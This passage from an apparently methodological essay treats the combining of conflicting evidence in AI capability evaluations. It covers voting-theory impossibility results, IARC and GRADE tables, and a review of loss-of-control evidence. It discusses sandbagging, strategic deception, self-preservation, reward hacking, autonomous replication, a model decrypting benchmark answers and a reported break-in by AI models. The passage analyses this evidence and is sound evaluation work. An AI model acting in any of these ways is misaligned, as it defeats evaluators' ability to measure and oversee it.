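Evaluators could compare two capability levels first, then compare the better-supported one with the third. But if the pairwise comparisons form a cycle, the result depends on which pair they compare first, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. Starting with High and Middle leads to Low, starting with Middle and Low leads to High, and starting with Low and High leads to Middle.

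### Stegenga's theorem

A better way of counting won't remove the problem entirely. *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence* (Stegenga, 2011) adapts a result about elections by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It shows that with at least two kinds of evidence and at least three hypotheses, no rule that uses only rankings can satisfy four conditions together. One condition is that the rule must accept any combination of rankings.

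Unanimity requires that if every indicator ranks Middle above Low, the rule does too. Stegenga considers this a good guide with occasional exceptions. For example, two doctors might each report giving the same patient a helpful drug. Each report alone is good news, but the two drugs together are lethal.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to order two levels using only how the indicators rank those two. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, violates this. Suppose a level gets three points for first place, two for second and one for last. Three indicators rank the levels High, Middle, Low, and two rank them Middle, Low, High. Middle beats High by 12 points to 11. If the last two indicators instead rank the levels Middle, High, Low, then High beats Middle by 13 to 12, even though no indicator has changed its order of High and Middle.

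The ordered output condition requires a method to rank all the levels, whatever the indicators show. The ranking may contain ties but not cycles. Majority comparison fails this condition in the example above.

Non-dictatorship requires that no single indicator always overrides the others. Okasha's *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011), which applies Arrow's theorem to choices between scientific theories, defines a dictator as a criterion whose strict rankings always become the overall ones. If evaluators always followed the project test and used the other indicators only to break its ties, the project test would be a dictator. Levelwise tallying comes close to this when a dossier has only one strong indicator.

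The proof shows that the other three conditions produce a dictator. If every indicator puts Middle either first or last, the rule must do the same. Suppose it gave Low, Middle, High, for example. Every indicator could be changed to rank High above Low without changing how either compares with Middle. By independence, the rule would still put Low above Middle and Middle above High, and so Low above High, but by unanimity it would have to put High above Low.

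Suppose Middle starts last in every indicator's ranking and moves to first place in one ranking after another. At some indicator, the rule's output must jump from Middle last to Middle first. This is the pivotal indicator. Now suppose it ranks Low above Middle and Middle above High, while all earlier indicators rank Middle first and all later ones rank it last. Every indicator then orders Low and Middle as it did just before the jump, when the rule put Middle last, so the rule puts Low above Middle. Every indicator also orders Middle and High as it did just after the jump, when the rule put Middle first, so the rule puts Middle above High.

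The rule therefore puts Low above High, however the other indicators rank those two. The same argument works with Low and High exchanged, so the pivotal indicator alone decides between them. Repeating the argument for each other pair gives an indicator that decides that pair. These must all be the same indicator, since otherwise some combination of rankings would produce a cycle in the output.

### Strength of support

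The theorem does not apply to a yes-or-no claim, because with only two hypotheses a simple majority of indicators satisfies all four conditions. It therefore does not affect the earlier comparison of two dossiers.

It also doesn't apply to rules that use how strongly an indicator supports each level, because Stegenga's version of independence excludes that information. Okasha takes this response from the economist Amartya Sen. But to break the cycle, the evaluators need some way to compare strength of support across indicators, not just within each one. If the project test separates High from Middle more sharply than it separates Middle from Low, they still don't know whether it favours High over Middle more strongly than the expert review favours Middle over High.

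Likelihoods provide a common scale, since a probability of 0.2 means the same for every test. Okasha gives the example of multiplying prior probabilities by likelihoods, a rule that avoids the impossibility result. Stegenga replies that in much of empirical science nobody can determine the likelihoods, though people can often still say which hypothesis a result supports more. Evaluators of AI models are usually in that position.

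Stegenga acknowledges in a footnote that information could be richer than a ranking but poorer than an exact measure, though he knows of no general way to obtain it. Grades might provide such information. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes that scientists grade each theory on each criterion using one shared scale, such as Excellent to Poor. He shows that infinitely many rules for combining these grades satisfy conditions resembling Arrow's, although his independence condition concerns adding or removing an option. He favours Majority Judgment, which gives each theory its median grade and breaks ties using the grades around the median. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* also replaces rankings with shared verbal verdicts.

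The evaluators could grade how well each level explains each result:

| Level | Project test | Expert review | Design test | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | Bad | Poor | Poor |
| Middle | Fair | Good | Bad | Fair |
| Low | Bad | Poor | Fair | Poor |

These grades are consistent with the three rankings that produced the cycle, yet Middle now wins. The evaluators must assume that "fair" means the same for a project test as for an expert review, which is a strong assumption when different people grade the two.

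Taking the median also limits the effect of one mistaken grade, which is why Boyer-Kassem prefers it to averaging. But it can also hide an important piece of evidence. If "bad" on the design test meant that a Middle model could hardly ever get such a score, that result alone would nearly rule Middle out, whatever the median was. A theory can be simple enough overall while doing badly on one criterion, but a capability level that fails a hoop test should not be kept just because two other results fit it.

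*Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* is more pessimistic about richer information as a way out. It argues that people would have to distinguish implausibly small differences in virtues such as simplicity, even if they measured different virtues on different kinds of scale. Boyer-Kassem requires only a few grades, but his result assumes that everyone uses the same scale for every criterion.

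### Why evidence differs from votes

Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, objects to the analogy with elections itself. There may be good reasons to give every voter equal weight, but fairness doesn't require evaluators to weight tests equally. They should give more weight to tests they know are more reliable or more relevant.

Lehtinen illustrates this with three sources of evidence that rank hypotheses $x$, $y$ and $z$ in a cycle, but with scores attached.

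| Hypothesis | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.1, 0.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
| $y$ | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| $z$ | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.03 |

With equal weights, $y$ wins. If source 3 is extremely reliable and the others are not, $z$ wins easily. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the rankings ignores the sources' reliability, which should determine the choice.

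He adds that people who include a test have already judged it relevant, so they must know something about its weight. That is true, but it may not be enough to break a cycle, because the evaluators can agree that the project test and the expert review both deserve some weight without agreeing which deserves more. Lehtinen accepts that judging a test relevant doesn't fix its exact weight. If evaluators know nothing about how the tests compare, he advises them to try to find out before combining the results. Unlike the organisers of an election, they can return to the tests and examine what went wrong.

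Lehtinen also finds a gap in Stegenga's defence of independence. Stegenga argues that adding an absurd rival, such as a blue-cheese model of the solar system, should not reverse the order of two serious models. This argument concerns changes to the list of hypotheses, whereas the theorem's independence condition keeps the list fixed and changes the rankings, as in the Borda example. Someone could therefore accept that adding a capability level should not change the order of the existing ones and still reject independence.

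One reason to reject independence is that it makes a rule treat each pair of levels separately, so the rule can't use the fact that each indicator gave a consistent ranking of all three. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) also attributes the theorem to missing information, but disagrees with Okasha about where that information is lost.

### Whether every ranking can occur

Another reply is that real evidence can't produce every combination of rankings, although the theorem requires the rule to handle them all. Morreau (2013) makes this argument about scientific theories in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*. New data can change which theory fits best, but not which is simplest. In his toy model with seven theories and two criteria, an unrestricted rule would have to handle over two billion combinations of rankings, of which at most 511 can occur.

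Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, grants the point but replies that much smaller sets of combinations can still lead to an impossibility. Showing that some combinations never occur is therefore not enough to avoid one, and Morreau proves a version of the theorem that needs less variety. The economist John Weymark found that the conditions can be met for two criteria, one of them fixed, when neither allows ties. Even then, a single criterion decides at least one pair in any group of three theories.

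Okasha suggests that scientists may avoid the problem partly because many of their choices are between two theories, partly because they have more information than rankings alone, and partly because the possible rankings are restricted.

*Confirmational Holism and Theory Choice* (2020) argues that evidence also restricts the rankings. A result supports a hypothesis only together with auxiliary assumptions, and the paper contends that this typically stops the theorem from applying. In a capability test, one such assumption is that the model was trying. But doubting that assumption can add rankings, as the design test shows.

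### When majorities cannot cycle

Stegenga mentions that the economist Duncan Black found a restriction that avoids Arrow's result, but finds it hard to imagine an independent reason to impose a restriction on evidence. Capability levels provide such a reason because they have a natural order, so a result typical of one level should fit the neighbouring levels better than more distant ones.

Black's condition is that every ranking falls away on both sides of its favourite. With three levels, this means only that Middle is never last. Four of the six possible rankings without ties satisfy it:

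- High, Middle, Low
- Middle, High, Low
- Middle, Low, High
- Low, Middle, High

If the number of indicators is odd and all their rankings have this shape, the median of their top-ranked levels beats every other level. The median is the middle one when these top-ranked levels are listed from lowest to highest, so more than half of the indicators have their top-ranked level at the median or above it. Each of those indicators ranks the median above any lower level, because the lower level is further from its top-ranked level. More than half also have their top-ranked level at the median or below it, so the median beats any higher level in the same way.

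Majorities therefore can't cycle among three levels. They can't cycle among more than three either, since a longer cycle would contain a cycle of three, and the argument rules that out for any three levels. Majority comparison then satisfies all four of Stegenga's conditions, because it no longer has to handle the rankings that can produce cycles. Two levels can tie if the number of indicators is even.

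Suppose the evaluators did not suspect Model M of sandbagging. Their ranking for the design test would then be Low, Middle, High. The three indicators would favour High, Middle and Low, so the median would be Middle, which beats each of the other levels by two indicators to one.

### How suspected sandbagging breaks the pattern

Some invented numbers show how much suspicion it takes to change the ranking. Suppose a Low model gets a near-zero score on the design test with probability 0.60, a Middle model with probability 0.10, and a High model that is trying with probability 0.02. A model that fails on purpose gets such a score with probability 0.90. Only High models do this, with probability $s$. The probability of a near-zero score from a High model is then

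$$0.02(1-s)+0.90s=0.02+0.88s.$$

| Chance that a High model sandbags | Probability of a near-zero score if High | Ranking of the levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | Low, Middle, High |
| 25% | 0.24 | Low, High, Middle |
| 75% | 0.68 | High, Low, Middle |

Once $s$ passes about 9%, High explains the score better than Middle, and the ranking no longer has Black's shape. The guarantee against cycles can therefore disappear even if the evaluators aren't convinced that M is sandbagging. Above about 66%, High becomes the best explanation.

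Without the guarantee, a cycle is possible but not certain. At 25%, the rankings from the design test, the project test and the expert review form the cycle. At 75%, High wins outright because it ranks first on both the project test and the design test.

The pattern breaks only because High models are more prone to sandbagging than Middle ones. If both sandbagged with the same probability, a Middle model would always be at least as likely as a High model to score near zero, because it would fail more often when it tried. The evaluators therefore need to settle whether stronger models are more inclined to hold back. Stronger models would plausibly be better at recognising a test and at failing it convincingly, but that ability doesn't show that they would sandbag more often.

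### Asking "at least this level?"

Evaluators can replace a choice among three levels with two yes-or-no questions: is M at least Middle, and is M at least High? Company frameworks with a series of thresholds, such as Anthropic's two for chemical and biological weapons, already divide the decision this way.

The simplest version uses only each indicator's favourite level. In the original cycle, the project test and the expert review support "at least Middle", but only the project test supports "at least High". A majority therefore supports the first claim but not the second, so the verdict is Middle. These two results can't contradict each other, because every indicator that supports "at least High" also supports "at least Middle". With an odd number of indicators, this procedure always selects the median favourite, even when some rankings lack Black's shape.

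It gives up independence to do so. If suspicion of sandbagging rises from 25% to 75%, the design test's first choice changes from Low to High, and the verdict moves from Middle to High. The design test already ranked High above Middle at 25%, but that ranking didn't affect the verdict because the procedure counts only first choices.

Evaluators do better if they grade each result separately for each question. Suppose M passes two easy tests and fails a hard one, and the results are independent given M's capability level. The probabilities are invented.

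| Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes first easy test | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Passes second easy test | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Fails hard test | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| All three together | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

All three rankings have Black's shape, and two of them put High first, so the median favourite is High. But Middle explains the results about three times as well. This happens because an easy test hardly distinguishes High from Middle, and the rankings don't show how small the difference is.

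Without these numbers, the evaluators could still grade the easy passes as strong evidence for "at least Middle" and almost no evidence for "at least High". They would grade the hard failure as evidence against "at least High" and nearly ignore it for "at least Middle". They would have two dossiers to compare for each question and could use the methods for yes-or-no claims. Because they grade the questions separately, they should check that they haven't answered yes to "at least High" and no to "at least Middle".

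Sandbagging still complicates the question of whether M is at least High. If a High model has a 25% chance of sandbagging, the near-zero design score has probability 0.60 for Low, 0.10 for Middle and 0.24 for High. The score counts against "at least Middle" because it is more probable for Low than for Middle or High. Its effect on "at least High" depends on how the probability that M isn't High is split between Low and Middle. If Low has more than 28% of that probability, the score counts against "at least High", and if Low has less, it counts in favour. Evaluators who can't judge that proportion should leave the design test out of both dossiers for "at least High" until they have better evidence that M was trying.

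## Combining indicators with a fixed table

Evaluators who see the grades before they choose a rule can choose the verdict by choosing the rule. Levelwise tallying favours the claim about Model M, weights of 3, 2 and 0.5 count against it, and the grades are compatible with both. A fixed table prevents this by setting the verdicts in advance. It lists the possible combinations of evidence, such as good evidence for a claim with poor evidence against it, and gives a verdict for each. The evaluators then grade the evidence and look up the verdict.

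Grading the indicators still takes judgement, but a reader who disagrees with the verdict can see whether to dispute a grade or the table. However, whoever writes the table has to foresee every combination of grades that matters, and the combinations they most often miss are those in which the evidence conflicts.

### Cancer, climate and medicine

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances and other exposures by how good the evidence is that they cause cancer. In its current rules, IARC (2019) divides the evidence into three streams: studies of people, experiments on animals, and research on mechanisms, meaning how the agent acts in the body. A working group grades each stream and then combines the grades. Human evidence is "sufficient" if it establishes a causal link. It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but chance,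 bias or some third factor could still explain the results. The main rows of the table, slightly simplified, are these:

| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | Carcinogenic (Group 1) |
| Limited | Sufficient | Any | Probably carcinogenic (Group 2A) |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Probably carcinogenic (Group 2A) |
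| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B) |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B) |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | Possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B) |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Not classifiable (Group 3) |

"Probably" and "possibly" rank the strength of the evidence here and don't stand for probabilities. An exposure in a high group doesn't necessarily cause many cancers.

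If good studies of people contradict each other, the working group may grade the human evidence "inadequate", the same grade it gives when there are no studies. In the table, positive evidence from one stream usually counts regardless of what the other streams show. The main exception is strong evidence that a cancer mechanism in animals does not operate in humans, which can override the animal evidence and move an agent from Group 2B to Group 3.

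IARC's rules are unclear about one serious conflict, in which several excellent studies of people find no cancer but the animal evidence is sufficient. Under the text of the rules, sufficient animal evidence alone generally puts an agent in Group 2B. But the table's row for that verdict requires inadequate human evidence, and combinations not listed in the table go to Group 3. The working group would have to use its judgement, and IARC allows it to depart from the framework in exceptional cases if it explains why.

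The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) grades evidence and agreement separately. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. A finding on which many good studies disagree can be rated "robust evidence, low agreement", while one that rests on two small studies with matching results can be rated "limited evidence, high agreement". Authors can also state their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, which generally rises with both grades.

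The grid doesn't fix the level of confidence, so two teams in the same cell can report different levels. The grades for evidence and agreement also overlap. Authors grade evidence partly on its consistency, so the same conflict can lower both grades. Mastrandrea and colleagues don't say whether agreement means agreement between studies or between experts.

Reviewers using GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, set an initial rating by type of study and then adjust it. *Core GRADE 4*, by Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, describes a simplified version in which randomised trials start as high-certainty evidence and other studies of treatments start as low-certainty evidence. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias or unexplained conflict between studies.

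*Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps for deciding whether differences between studies should lower the rating of the evidence. Before looking at the results, reviewers write down a few reasons why studies might differ, ideally no more than three, and predict the direction of each difference. If the results then differ substantially and their confidence intervals barely overlap, the reviewers check which side of a chosen threshold, such as the smallest benefit that matters to patients, each result falls on. They keep the rating the same if most results are on one side. If a substantial proportion are on each side, they test the explanations they wrote down. If one is credible, they split the evidence into two groups and rate each separately; otherwise they lower the rating.

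Writing the prediction first matters because it is easy to invent an explanation afterwards. Reviewers of HIV treatment for patients who also had tuberculosis expected early treatment to do worse in those with the weakest immune systems. The results suggested the opposite, though the difference could have been due to chance. Evaluators of AI models could predict that failures will cluster in tests with small token budgets. If they are right, the failures don't conflict with the successes, because the two occurred under different conditions.

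### Rating the evidence for loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, applied rules of this kind to AI. By loss of control they mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. From published threat models they took eight properties that could contribute to it:

- agency, the ability to plan and act autonomously
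- autonomous replication, in which a model creates and maintains copies of itself
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model pursues a wrong goal that happened to produce good results in training
- persuasion
- reward hacking, which exploits flaws in the reward that trains the model
- self-preservation
- situational awareness
- strategic deception

Uuk and colleagues then chose 19 studies. Some covered more than one property, so there were 25 pairs of study and property to rate. The selection favoured influential work, and they acknowledge that this probably over-represents striking positive results.

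Three of the authors rated each pair separately on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the test measures the property it claims to measure, content validity is whether it covers all the important aspects, and external validity is whether the result carries over to real use. Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. Each study then received a label:

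| Ratings | Study supports the property | Study counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| At least two reasonable, none insufficient | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| Mostly caution, none insufficient | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Any insufficient | Speculative | Speculative |

The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. Three further rules turn the study labels into a verdict on each property.

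- "Highly plausible" requires at least one study with that label and no weak or strong study in the opposite direction. "Highly implausible" works the same way.
- "Weakly plausible" applies if that is the best evidence and its direction is dominant or uncontested. "Weakly implausible" works the same way.
- "Speculative" applies if every study is speculative or if the evidence is contradictory. Evidence is contradictory if there are high-quality studies on both sides, or weak studies on both sides in roughly equal numbers.

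All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 ratings, and two of the three agreed on nearly all the rest. Agreement beyond chance is a modest 0.24 by Fleiss' kappa but 0.67 by Gwet's AC1. The two statistics differ because 79% of individual ratings were "caution", which makes the correction for chance in Fleiss' kappa large. The raters also had access to the same AI-generated lists of possible flaws, so their ratings were not fully independent.

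### The verdicts

Uuk and colleagues also estimated what stricter and more generous raters would have concluded. In the table, "weak" means weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the column, and "high" means highly plausible or highly implausible.

| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2 weak, 1 speculative | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
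| Autonomous replication | 1 weak | 1 weak | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 weak | None | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
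| Situational awareness | 2 weak, 1 speculative | 2 weak, 1 high | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 4 weak, 2 speculative | 1 weak | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

No study scored "reasonable" on external validity. The tests mostly used artificial settings, and many of them heavily prompted the model towards the behaviour being tested. Uuk and colleagues suggest that good external validity may be impossible for the most dangerous properties, because nobody can responsibly test them under realistic conditions. Weak evidence for such a property may therefore be due more to limits on testing than to the model lacking the property.

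No number of weak studies can produce a strong verdict under these rules. Goal misgeneralisation has one study, which may have recorded only inconsistent behaviour, yet it gets the same verdict as strategic deception, which has four weak studies for it and one against. The verdict on strategic deception is reasonable if the four studies share a flaw, such as prompts that nudge the model towards deceiving, and too cautious if they don't. The rules also don't account for one study supporting several properties. A study of models that blackmail and sabotage in a simulated company supports agency, self-preservation and strategic deception, so a mistake in it would affect all three verdicts.

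Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", the strongest verdict that any property received, without using a rule to combine the eight verdicts. But they describe the properties as necessary for loss of control. If they are right, loss of control can't be more probable than the least probable property, so a summary should also reflect the weakest verdicts, such as "weakly implausible" for situational awareness.

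### Poor evidence and conflicting evidence under one label

Only two studies dealt with autonomous replication. Pan and colleagues reported that AI systems could replicate themselves, but didn't demonstrate the whole process. Black and colleagues tested many of the separate skills that replication requires and found that models fell short. Both studies received "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the other indicators. With one weak study on each side, the verdict is "speculative".

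The verdict would have been the same if both studies had been worthless. All three raters would write "speculative" next to autonomous replication, but for two incompatible reasons. One rater considered the content validity of both studies insufficient, which makes both speculative, so the verdict follows from poor evidence. The other two found both studies usable, so the verdict follows from the conflict between the studies.

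If the studies are poor, researchers should run better ones, but if they conflict, researchers should find out why, perhaps by giving the same models both kinds of test. Conflicting studies could both be right, since a model might copy itself in an easy setting and still lack the skills to obtain money or computers in a hard one. The IPCC's grid would have distinguished poor evidence from conflicting evidence, because raters who found a conflict could have reported low agreement.

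### How one study became the strongest

Six studies dealt with situational awareness. The strongest, by Phuong and colleagues, found that models failed tests of it. That study received the only "highly" label in the review, though the label depends on how the raters voted.

| Rater | Construct | Content | External | Label from these ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reasonable | Caution | Caution | Weakly implausible |
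| Second | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |
| Third | Caution | Reasonable | Caution | Weakly implausible |
| Majority on each dimension | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |

Two of the three raters gave scores that lead to "weakly implausible". But the raters voted on each kind of validity separately, so the group reached a label that only one rater's scores supported. Voting theorists call this the discursive dilemma, and it can happen whenever a group votes on a rule's inputs and then applies the rule. Evaluators who use a table should therefore also apply it to each rater's scores and compare the results.

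The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case thought less of the same tests and graded their proxy validity for situational awareness as weak.

It is also unclear which side some studies support. Uuk and colleagues count a study by Laine and colleagues against situational awareness partly because its scores were correlated with general ability, which raises doubts about what the test measures. Given such doubts, the study would belong in neither dossier, leaving two usable studies on each side.

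Stricter scoring can strengthen the verdict to "highly implausible". If a strict rater downgrades the two weak supporting studies to "speculative", the rules ignore them, and no study then opposes the one by Phuong and colleagues. That verdict also requires the same rater not to mark down either of that study's two "reasonable" scores, although one rater had already marked down each of them.

The move to "weakly plausible" under generous scoring is harder to explain. Higher ratings can make a study count for more, but they can't change its direction. At best, three usable studies would support situational awareness and three would count against it, with the one by Phuong and colleagues still "highly implausible". Under the written rules, that mix should be "speculative". The generous verdict of "highly plausible" for strategic deception has a similar problem, because the rules don't allow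 it while any usable study points the other way, and one still would. Uuk and colleagues varied how strictly a rater would score but not the rules, so these changes of verdict are at most a rough guide to how fragile the results are.

### A combination without a verdict

The baseline verdict on situational awareness doesn't follow from the written rules either. "Highly implausible" is unavailable because two weak studies support the property. "Weakly implausible" requires the best evidence to be rated weakly implausible, but the best study is rated highly implausible. Read literally, the rules point to "speculative", since there are two weak studies on each side. Uuk and colleagues explain their verdict by saying that weak opposition rules out "highly implausible" and leaves "weakly implausible". That is sensible, but the rules in the main text have no clause for a high-quality study that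 only weaker studies oppose, and the appendix repeats them without adding one.

Model M is such a case. The following invented ratings match the grades that the evaluators gave earlier.

| Indicator | Construct | Content | External | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1: two projects finished | Caution | Reasonable | Reasonable | Highly plausible |
| F2: high benchmark score | Insufficient | Caution | Caution | Speculative |
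| A1: staff no faster | Caution | Caution | Caution | Weakly implausible |
| A2: reports rejected | Caution | Caution | Caution | Weakly implausible |

A1 and A2 rule out a verdict of "highly plausible". The best evidence is F1, which is neither weakly plausible nor weakly implausible, so neither "weakly" verdict applies. The evidence isn't contradictory under the rules, because there is no high-quality indicator against the claim and no weakly plausible one for it. Not every indicator is speculative either. The evaluators therefore have no verdict, even though they have followed every instruction.

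They could fill the gap in at least three ways. If they let weak opposition lower the best label by one step, as Uuk and colleagues assumed for situational awareness, the claim is weakly plausible. If they count the usable indicators on each side, the claim is weakly implausible by two to one. If they treat any unresolved conflict as a contradiction, the claim is speculative. The situational awareness precedent doesn't help them choose between the first two rules, because the best study there was also on the more numerous side.

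The possible leak causes a further problem, because a slightly greater suspicion of it can remove the strongest indicator in the case. Under the rubric of Uuk and colleagues, construct validity is insufficient if a study fails to address an obvious alternative explanation such as memorisation. If the raters decide the leak is one, F1 drops from "highly plausible" straight to "speculative", because a single "insufficient" outweighs two "reasonable" ratings. A1 and A2 are then unopposed, and the verdict is "weakly implausible".

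A table could avoid part of this problem by reporting the best usable evidence on each side. Model M would get "high for, low against", and autonomous replication would get "low for, low against". A property with only speculative studies would get "none for, none against". The table wouldn't show which side is stronger, but it would cover every combination and distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of usable evidence.

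### Evidence from newer models

The review covers models released up to mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues describe as one generation behind the most capable ones. They present their verdicts as a baseline for monitoring and warn that the verdicts don't set an upper bound on what more capable models might do.

Several of the 2026 findings discussed earlier bear on situational awareness, including the audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and the BrowseComp cases. Uuk and colleagues' memorisation objection to earlier positive studies applies less well to the BrowseComp cases. A model may recognise a public benchmark because it has seen the questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 also acted on that recognition by decrypting the answers. A verdict of "weakly implausible" is hard to defend for these newer models.

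The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is better evidence of agency than any staged office scenario, though it isn't enough to show that a model could maintain copies of itself.

The rubric treats evidence from a single model or scenario as having severe sample bias, which makes its external validity insufficient and the evidence speculative. A real break-in by one company's models would therefore count for nothing, while a simulation that included several companies' models could count as weakly plausible. The rule makes sense for claims about AI models in general. But one well-documented case can be a smoking gun for the claim that some existing model has a dangerous ability, so evaluators need a separate row in the table for incidents.

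### Glyphosate

Written procedures don't guarantee agreement. In March 2015, IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Later that year, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017) compare the two assessments in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*. They worked for EFSA and for the German institute that helped prepare the European assessment, so their paper gives one side's account. Scientists on the other side have accused the European assessment of serious flaws.

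The two bodies were judging different things. IARC judged glyphosate together with all the commercial products that contain it. The European assessment judged glyphosate itself, and regulators assess each product separately because other ingredients may be more toxic. If one of those ingredients causes cancer, IARC could be right about the products and EFSA about the chemical. The European process also estimates exposure and risk, whereas IARC asks only whether an agent can cause cancer.

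EFSA and IARC also admitted different evidence. Most of the animal experiments were unpublished, industry-funded studies. EFSA read the original reports, while IARC, following its own principles, used summaries that regulators had published more than a decade earlier. EFSA therefore included five valid studies that IARC did not consider, two in mice and three in rats. An outside evaluator who sees only a developer's summary of its internal tests is in much the same position as IARC. Reading the original reports helps, but it also means relying more on studies that an interested party ran.

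The human evidence shows the difference in weighing most clearly, because both bodies reviewed the same studies. Some case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't, linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Cohort studies, which follow people over time, did not confirm the link. IARC graded this as limited evidence. Most of the European experts called it very limited and insufficient for classification, citing low statistical power, inconsistent results and the greater weight they gave to the cohort study. Both used essentially the same definition of "limited", which the European rules had taken from IARC.

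*The IARC Monographs* (2019) describes how IARC revised its procedure after this dispute, including by combining all three streams in a single step. Applying the current table to the 2015 grades still shows how much the two sides had to disagree about to reach different verdicts. IARC graded the evidence as limited for humans, sufficient for animals and strong for mechanisms, which gives Group 2A. Lowering only the animal grade leaves the verdict at 2A, because strong mechanistic evidence is enough to support it. Lowering only the mechanistic grade doesn't change the verdict either. Lowering both moves the agent to 2B, and it reaches Group 3 only if the human evidence is also lowered to inadequate.

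A dispute over only one stream therefore could not have produced such a large difference. Tarazona and colleagues report that the European assessment differed on all three. It used additional evidence on animals and on damage to genes, so giving both bodies the same reports might have brought those grades closer. Both bodies already had the same human studies, so sharing reports would not have brought the grades for that stream closer.

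## Overall judgement, written rules and estimated numbers compared

IARC and EFSA both had written procedures but disagreed about glyphosate, because their conclusions depended heavily on how their experts graded the studies. One response is to drop separate grades and judge the whole body of evidence at once, since judgement decides the outcome anyway. The opposite response is to require people to state their judgements as numbers, so that others can check the arithmetic.

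### Cumulative arguments and rival explanations

The theologian John Henry Newman defended overall judgement in *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870). He argued that people reach many of their firm conclusions by combining separate probabilities, none of which would be enough alone, and that no formal rule describes how they do it.

The philosopher Basil Mitchell developed the idea in *The Justification of Religious Belief* (1973). In one of his examples, two explorers find a hole in the ground, and only one thinks it looks odd. They find smaller holes nearby and, later, part of a building plan in a cave. The plan suggests that the holes once held wooden posts. Someone who had given each hole a fixed weight as evidence when they found it would have undervalued them all.

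Pardo and Allen (2008) argue in *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation* that courts reason in a similar way. Each party offers a version of events that would explain the evidence, and jurors may construct others. In a civil case, they find for whichever side the most plausible version supports. An explanation is better if it is consistent and simple, explains many different kinds of fact, fits what people already know and doesn't rely on assumptions invented for the occasion. There is no formula for combining these qualities. If the explanations are equally good or equally bad, the party with the burden of proof loses.

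Supporters of the claim about Model M could say that M is an erratic researcher that occasionally completes a project but usually writes poor reports, and that it saves staff no time because they have to check everything. This explains all four indicators, including the two that the evaluators counted against the claim. Opponents could say that M copied two leaked solutions and is otherwise a good coder that can't do research. This also explains all four indicators, but it assumes a leak that nobody has found. A reader might reasonably prefer the first explanation, although neither dossier dominated when the evaluators compared grades.

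The conclusion also depends on the standard of proof. Pardo and Allen write that jurors in a criminal trial should acquit if there is a plausible innocent explanation, even if guilt explains the evidence better. By that standard, a plausible leak would be enough to reject the claim about M.

Pardo and Allen also show that the weight of a piece of evidence depends on which explanations are being compared. Suppose the owner of a missing necklace finds it in the maid's pocket. If everyone agrees that somebody stole it, this is good evidence that the maid did. It is much weaker evidence of theft if the dispute is about whether the owner gave it to her, because she could also have put a gift in her pocket. Similarly, F1 is good evidence that M worked out the two solutions rather than guessing them, but poor evidence that M worked them out rather than copying them.

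### Indicators that change each other's weight

Evaluators who add up separate weights for each indicator can reach badly wrong conclusions when one indicator changes the meaning of another. Suppose a model finishes a research project using only a hundredth of its token allowance. Each fact alone is evidence that the model can do research, because models without the ability seldom finish and tend to keep trying until their allowance runs out. The following probabilities are invented.

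| Result | Probability if capable | Probability if not | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the project | 0.50 | 0.05 | +10 |
| Uses very few tokens | 0.30 | 0.15 | +3 |
| Does both | 0.05 | 0.04 | +1 |

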